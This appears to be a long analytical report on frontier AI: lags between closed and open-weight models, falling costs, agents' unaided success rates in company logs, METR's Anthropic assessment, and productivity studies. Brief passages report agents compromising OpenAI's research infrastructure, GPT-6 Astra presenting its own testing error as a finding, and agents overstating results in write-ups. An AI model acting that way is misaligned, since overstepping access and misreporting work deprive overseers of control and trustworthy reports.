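The last two rows count a near-tie as a match, and differences of a point or two are within the margin of error. The order of the labs also changes. Google led in February but then fell behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the *Epoch Brief* of 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Meta belongs to a slightly slower group. Its Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 passed that level.

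Judging by these cases, a customer who can use any of the three leading suppliers loses at most about three months if one of them withholds a model. Suppose a job needs an ECI of 180, which the trend line since 2024 would reach in about September 2027. The second and third suppliers would probably reach it by the end of that year. With a lag of four to ten months, the first open-weight model would reach it between January and July 2028.

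These short lags apply to general ability. A single lab may keep a specialised capability to itself for longer, or all the labs may restrict it at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with some cybersecurity work.

### The price of a fixed capability

Once several developers can offer a capability, its price tends to fall quickly. AISI compared the cost of open-weight and closed models on tasks that both solved every time. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

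The price of the same result thus fell by a factor of 2.5 in one case and about 45 in the other, and no single rate of decline describes both. Both figures may overstate the fall, because they come from tasks that the two models being compared always solve, which are relatively easy, and because AISI used the developers' advertised prices although it ran the open-weight models elsewhere.

The newest models show a similar drop in token prices. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. It scores higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, but its launch prices are a fifth of what Fable 5's were in June. The accounting migration that would have cost $1,250 with Fable 5 would cost $250 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, if both used the same number of tokens.

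Companies probably would not save as much as a model's lower price per token suggests, because the model may use more tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its average cost was $2.11 per task. It is more accurate to compare the cost of a finished job, since a model that charges a fifth as much per token but uses twice as many tokens costs two-fifths as much.

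AI bills also do not necessarily fall when the price of a fixed capability does. An attempt at AISI's long attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so customers who always bought the newest model paid the same price for more ability. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a similar pattern, in which the cost of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

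A company can expect routine work to move to cheaper models within months of the first closed model that handles it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automation. Amazon aims its open-weight model, Ergo, at this kind of work. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If a person has to spend an hour repairing each failure, Ergo's 20 extra failures per hundred tasks could easily cost more than the company saves on tokens.

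### What the lags leave out

Every lag above starts from the day a closed model went on sale or its maker announced it, but labs have often had the model for longer. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement and three and a half months before the public could buy a model of that class. Counting this earlier access makes no difference to customers, but it could add months to the lag for a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading labs are.

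The lag could also grow. Leading labs can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has them, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more in the next few years. They can also train on feedback from their many users, and Interconnects considers this the first clear technical area they could dominate.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs enough hardware to run them. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, the weights fill 3 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 22 of them, which means three standard eight-chip servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut this to 11 chips, possibly with some loss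 of quality.

A small firm would therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which can stop offering it or change its price. The firm could still move to another host, which it can't do with a closed model. If the firm wants a model that runs on its own office computers, it should assume a lag closer to a year.

Developers can also deliberately weaken a capability. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal offset only a small part of the general progress, and AISI still found the new model level with Mythos 5. A general index may overstate what an open-weight model can do in a field its maker has restricted, but so far only slightly.

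Finally, the lag depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg, and had kept Qwen3-Max closed the year before. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in an essay in July 2024, but the company offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. But Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, and Amazon and Mistral both released large open-weight models this autumn.

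The open-weight frontier thus depends on whether a few companies choose to release their weights. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on Raschka's index in December could have been as long as Ergo's six months, unless another Chinese developer had a model in between. Such decisions don't affect weights that are already public, but an organisation that depends on an open-weight model should not count on an open-weight successor.

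## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents every day and keep logs of what staff asked for, what the agent did and when a person stepped in. The logs cover real work, including vague requests that a test designer would normally avoid. A company can use them to calculate its agents' unaided success rate, which is the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without human intervention.

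Logs have problems that timed tests don't. Staff choose what to delegate and delegate different work as agents improve, and nobody times a person doing the same job. The companies also sell the products they are measuring and decide what to publish. OpenAI has released the most detail. Anthropic let METR study its internal data but kept much of the evidence out of METR's published findings.

### How OpenAI measures success

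OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, uses an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the work researchers delegated to agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent assigned to it succeeded and whether a researcher intervened. Task lengths in these logs are therefore estimates, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks.

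Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 in several bands of task length. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting every success in that band would give a rate more than twice the unaided one.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier marks 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain, and 46% of the other 70 succeeded. The true success rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%.

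Other records at the company don't depend on the classifier. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. In mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

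Surveys are weaker evidence than logs. In November OpenAI reported that its median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents, but the trade was hypothetical. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey of Anthropic's staff in May, it concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

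### Success rates in March and October

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI had updated its method since September, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

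The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as agents failing 75% of the time, which is too harsh because that 75% can include tasks that agents finished with some help.

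These success rates also came at a high cost. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had risen 62% in a month, and OpenAI listed several possible causes, including more activity and a shift to more expensive models. A firm that spends $50 a day per employee may not get the same success rates, even with the same model.

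### What the success rates imply about horizons

METR's logistic formula can turn the two bands into a rough time horizon for real work. The calculation places each band at its geometric midpoint, 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones. The midpoints are one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between the two log-odds.

In October the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter band and −0.62 for the longer one, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. The 50% point is therefore 0.16 / 0.46, or 0.35 doublings, below the shorter band's midpoint. The 80% point is another 1.386 / 0.46, or about three doublings, below the 50% point.

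| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. If both results were right, agents would have become much better at occasionally finishing long jobs but barely better at dependably finishing short ones.

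The 80% result is too sensitive to small errors to support that conclusion. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have been 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon 32 minutes. At 39%, they would have been 1.9 hours and four minutes. A band with 500 sessions has a margin of error of about four percentage points from chance alone, before counting any mistakes by the classifier.

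The 50% horizon is steadier because the October rate for the shorter band was already close to 50%. The March figure is less certain because it requires a longer extrapolation.

Results for shorter tasks would be a direct check. The table shows what the two lines predict, with predictions in brackets.

| Human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 minutes | (70%) | (77%) |
| 30–60 minutes | (54%) | (68%) |
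| 1–2 hours | (37%) | (57%) |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents actually finished 85% of the 30-to-60-minute tasks in October, the 80% horizon would be more than 40 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, while the October line gives a ratio of eight. With METR's ratio, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be between 22 and 33 minutes.

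Errors in the classifier's time estimates would also make the 80% horizon too short. When the classifier puts some short tasks in the long band and some long tasks in the short band, the two bands' success rates move closer together. This flattens the fitted line, so it reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks.

On the same line, agents have about a 17% chance of finishing a 24-hour task unaided. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so the announcement is compatible with the 17% estimate. But a manager who read the announcement and handed over three-day jobs without further direction would usually not get finished work back.

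### How changes in delegation affect the trend

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate between March and October doesn't measure only the agents' improvement. Such changes could raise or lower the rate.

People may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks estimated at eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. The average user therefore made about twice as many of these requests. OpenAI also found that the median user's agents in its research organisation generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If the added tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same length, success rates understate how much the agents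 improved.

Staff also learn which jobs agents are good at. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring and serving code, and agents succeed at the reported rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57%, although no agent has improved. In OpenAI's September data, agents' work on monitoring increased markedly between January and August.

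A change in the mix of tasks probably explains only part of the rise. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of all two-to-four-hour tasks, slightly below their autumn rate for serving code alone. To explain the whole rise, the work researchers delegated in March would have had to be even harder, on average, than serving code. The comparison is rough because the rate for serving code covers tasks of all lengths.

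The agents' working conditions also changed. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it trained them on and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it moved work on its Astra model into higher-security environments. Agents that could reach fewer systems in October than in March may have failed at some tasks for that reason. A customer's agents might face more or fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

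### Google's records

Google has begun to publish similar data about its own staff in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared both companies' data with benchmarks. The ratios he gives imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two-band fit, but both use OpenAI's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

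Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development from using AI. Agents were automating some components, but people remained involved. OpenAI similarly expects its overall research pace to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

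If agents make half of a project's work ten times faster and leave the other half unchanged, the project takes 55% of its original time. The project as a whole is about 1.8 times as fast, even though logs of the automated half would show a tenfold speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after basing a team there from mid-August to late October 2026. The team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

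METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The omission matters because agents are weakest on work where success is hard to define.

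The main public evidence is a benchmark trend, not a record of delegated work. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

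METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the matter.

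Anthropic's earlier public wording shows why access matters. In an August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with these figures, but few readers would have guessed how close to two they were.

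METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Several readers have questioned what caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later, and help from agents may explain little of the speed-up.

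The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then grew at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's central estimate.

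If agents' help is the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time, because its researchers now use agents heavily too. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score in November fits that prediction, but one model is weak evidence. Both companies' scores over the next year should be better evidence than further argument about the past trend.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that charts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimated benchmark horizons from ECI scores and compared them with companies' internal records, matching models where he could. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks being built from tidy tasks that a computer can score. His critics object that he used the ECI, included no data from Anthropic and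 relied on company logs that contain impossible tasks.

The gap between METR's time horizons and those fitted to OpenAI's October data remains without the ECI conversion. METR reports a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests about eight hours at 80%. The fit to OpenAI's data gives 2.2 hours at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%, so the METR-based figures are about 18 and 30 times higher, respectively. The ratio at 50% is more reliable because it depends less on the fitted slope.

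The conversion matters much more for Naam's largest ratios. He puts the frontier's 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Starting from GPT-5, the rule that five ECI points double the horizon gives the September frontier of 166 points a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, and so an 80% horizon of only five to eight hours. That would make the ratio for OpenAI about 27 to 41.

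Some tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data no longer exist or the researcher forgot to grant access. METR tries to remove such faults from its tests, but they stay in a company's logs. The table shows OpenAI's October figures refitted on the assumption that a fixed share of tasks in both bands was impossible.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
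| None | 2.2 h | 16 min |
| 10% | 3.0 h | 26 min |
| 20% | 4.1 h | 44 min |
| 40% | 7.4 h | 2 h 25 min |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, the gap with METR's figures would shrink to about tenfold at 50% success and elevenfold at 80%. The impossible share can't have been more than 21% for monitoring, because agents completed 79% of those tasks, but it could have been higher for other work. Impossible tasks may therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. They also matter to employers, who pay for failed attempts whatever the reason.

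Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, whose agents may do better than those at OpenAI and Google. But a 33-fold lead would equal five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate, and the leading labs' public models have recently matched one another within weeks. Like the other labs, Anthropic has stronger models in-house than it has released, but nothing it has published suggests a lead that large. Naam asks Anthropic to publish data comparable to OpenAI's, which would be the best way to settle the question.

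METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times professionals who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier may be estimating how long a researcher who already knows the code would take. In METR's small comparison on its own software, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, its internal horizon of 2.2 hours would be between 11 and 40 hours on METR's scale.

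This difference could explain most of the gap, or all of it once impossible tasks are included. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI hasn't said whose working time the classifier estimates. The messiness of real work probably explains some of the gap too.

The logs are still the better starting point for an employer, who usually has an experienced employee's estimate of how long a job takes. If that estimate is half a day, OpenAI's October results suggest that an agent has somewhat less than an even chance of finishing unaided. Anyone who overlooked the difference in units would conclude from METR's 40 hours that success was nearly certain. However, even OpenAI's figures come from AI research at a company with exceptional access to agents.

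Naam's claim about growth is harder to support than his claim about the present level. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. The two-band fit shows the same pattern from March to October, but a change of a few percentage points in one band could remove it. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest update. Over seven months, that difference widens the gap by a factor of about 1.5.

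Agents at OpenAI would finish 80% of eight-hour tasks unaided between about May and October 2028 if their 80% horizon doubles every five months, as their 50% horizon did. The range comes from starting at an 80% horizon of either 33 or 16 minutes. The real uncertainty is wider, because the growth rate is based on data from only March and October, and the mix of tasks changed between them.

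## Studies that judge finished work and productivity

An agent's success rate depends on who decides what counts as success, which in OpenAI's logs is another AI agent. Employers need to know whether a client or colleague would accept the work, and whether the organisation produces more. Researchers study the first question by asking experts to judge finished work, and the second by comparing what people produce with and without AI.

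### Tests of whole jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on producing the files that professionals hand over at the end of a job. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Expert graders compared each model's deliverable with a professional's.

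In the launch results from autumn 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Scores had risen roughly linearly over time. Models did better when the task came with more context, so they would probably do worse in a job where they had to find that context themselves.

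*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, came out in the same season and had very different results. The researchers gave agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and judged whether a client would accept the work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and earned $1,720. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%.

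Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, since freelance projects run from start to finish and often involve media that agents handle badly. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% included incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as truncated videos and empty folders. Agents may fix missing files sooner than poor quality, so the score could rise quickly at first, then more slowly.

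Both launch results are also old. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier time horizon has grown about 15-fold since October 2025, so the 2.5% is weak evidence of what agents can do now. OpenAI has since become more confident about its own models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it promises "professional outputs that match industry standards", but it is describing a product it sells.

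The acceptance rate determines whether trying an agent first saves time. Suppose a task takes an expert eight hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the expert redoes every failed attempt from scratch. If half the attempts are acceptable, the average task takes 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours. At a 2.5% acceptance rate, it takes 8.8 hours, longer than the expert would take alone. The agent saves time only if its acceptance rate is higher than the checking time divided by the expert's time, which is 12.5% here.

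The choice of jobs also affects the score. SemiAnalysis, a research company, released a rival test called GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that fields shouldn't be chosen by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That makes sense for someone tracking the most valuable uses of frontier models, but a ministry planning its own clerical work would learn more from GDPval's broader selection.

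### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In a larger test in October, reported by Mantell and Stewart, the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

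In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would judge an employee by. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employer who read only the write-up could easily have missed the mistake.

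A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

The share of usable work stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones. If so, the last few requirements could take much longer to meet than the table implies.

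Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates the step in its daily work. This is good evidence of progress, but removing solved tasks holds down the average score. Anyone tracking the score over time should count those tasks as passed.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that both models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, despite the unusually large jump in ECI scores in November. Epoch is a small research organisation with high standards for its publications, so a firm with more routine work might accept more of what the models produce.

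### Code that passes tests but fails review

In software, researchers can compare automatic scoring with human judgement on the same piece of work. In March 2026 METR published a study of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers review before merging. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

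Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring.

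Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability, because the models couldn't revise their work after a review, as developers normally can. Better instructions or one round of comments might make many of the rejected changes acceptable. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

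Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting. Human-review scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at release. The study is therefore strong evidence that automatic scores were too high, but it only weakly indicates whether the gap is growing.

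OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Automatic tests can also be too strict, since a project's own tests may accept only one particular fix. OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed coding benchmarks. METR looked for them in a small sample and found valid work among the rejected changes on only one of 27 issues, so on this benchmark excessive strictness does little to offset the tests' leniency.

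### Open-ended research

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published in a paper the model has not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the improvement from each agent's invention with the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented method in which a model in training teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

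GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still did not fully match it. Their results therefore measure how well they could rebuild a known idea, and the next version of the test will need a newer paper.

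The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, while most attempts to invent a method fail, including those by people. An average researcher with the same budget might also have reached only a fraction of the gain. The comparison also covers only one method, so the difference between 15% and 2% may not reflect a lasting difference between the two models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) used unpublished research questions, so the models would not already know the answers. Agents did all the engineering on two of these questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Those researchers knew the questions best, though they may have favoured their own approach.

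The results of both tests fit METR's November findings on judgement tasks, where models also did worse than on checkable work. They also fit how AI companies work. AISI's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Measuring developers' output

Researchers have measured productivity most thoroughly in software, where every change leaves a record. The early experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with access to the tool completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

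In a 2025 randomised trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers a total of 246 tasks on code they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This shows why employees' own estimates of time saved are poor evidence. The trial tested models from early 2025, so its result is out of date as a measure of the tools.

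In February 2026 METR reported that developers in a later round were probably faster with AI, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably. Some developers stayed out of the study or held back certain tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helps most on the tasks that were left out, the measured gain was too low. Other researchers will face the same problem as people come to depend on agents.

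The best evidence from a single company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. The comparison group was colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

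The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use by individual developers accounts for a rise to about 1.5 times the early 2025 level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from AI or from something else. He et al. therefore estimate that AI multiplied the number of changes by between 1.5 and 2.09.

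Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. It is uncertain whether heavier use caused the larger gains, because productive people may simply use AI more. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The weaker result in older repositories is consistent with the slowdown METR found, which also involved mature projects.

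Evidence is mixed on whether experienced programmers gain more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 developers, in which beginners used AI most but experienced programmers got the productivity gains. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. The *Science* study covers AI use up to the end of 2024, so newer tools may explain the disagreement.

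The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that staff did not respond to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of changes. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. That is $37 to $61 per additional change, excluding staff time, depending on how much of the increase came from AI.

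The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't capture outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. In an earlier study of open-source projects, He and other colleagues found that the coding tool Cursor sped up development in the short term but made code more complex in the long term. The company in the newer study gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues consider its result an upper bound for the industry.

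### From code to released software

Changes to code are only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through to software release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

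| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Press reports often quote the 2.8 times figure for commits as a 180% increase. The gain in releases to users is 30%. A manager who measured lines of code would report an effect more than 50 times as large as a manager who measured releases would.

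Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which has less trouble finding users.

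### How the slowest step limits the gain

An agent that can do a task may add little output, because the other steps take as long as before and someone has to check the agent's work. For example, suppose moving to new accounting software takes a company's staff 200 hours, and an agent does the matching ten times faster. The staff still have to do the other steps at their usual speed and check the agent's matching.

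| Step | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Export, match and load the accounts | 120 hours | 12 hours |
| Check the agent's work | none | 20 hours |
| Explain odd entries | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Train staff and sign off | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Total | 200 hours | 112 hours |

With the agent, the job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agent did the matching instantly, the job would still take 100 hours, so faster matching can at most halve the total time. If the agent also halved the time spent explaining odd entries, it would save another 25 hours, about twice the 12 hours that matching still takes.

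An agent can shorten the schedule even less than it reduces the total hours of work. If only one person can explain the odd entries and has ten hours a week to do so, the migration takes at least five weeks, however fast the agent is.

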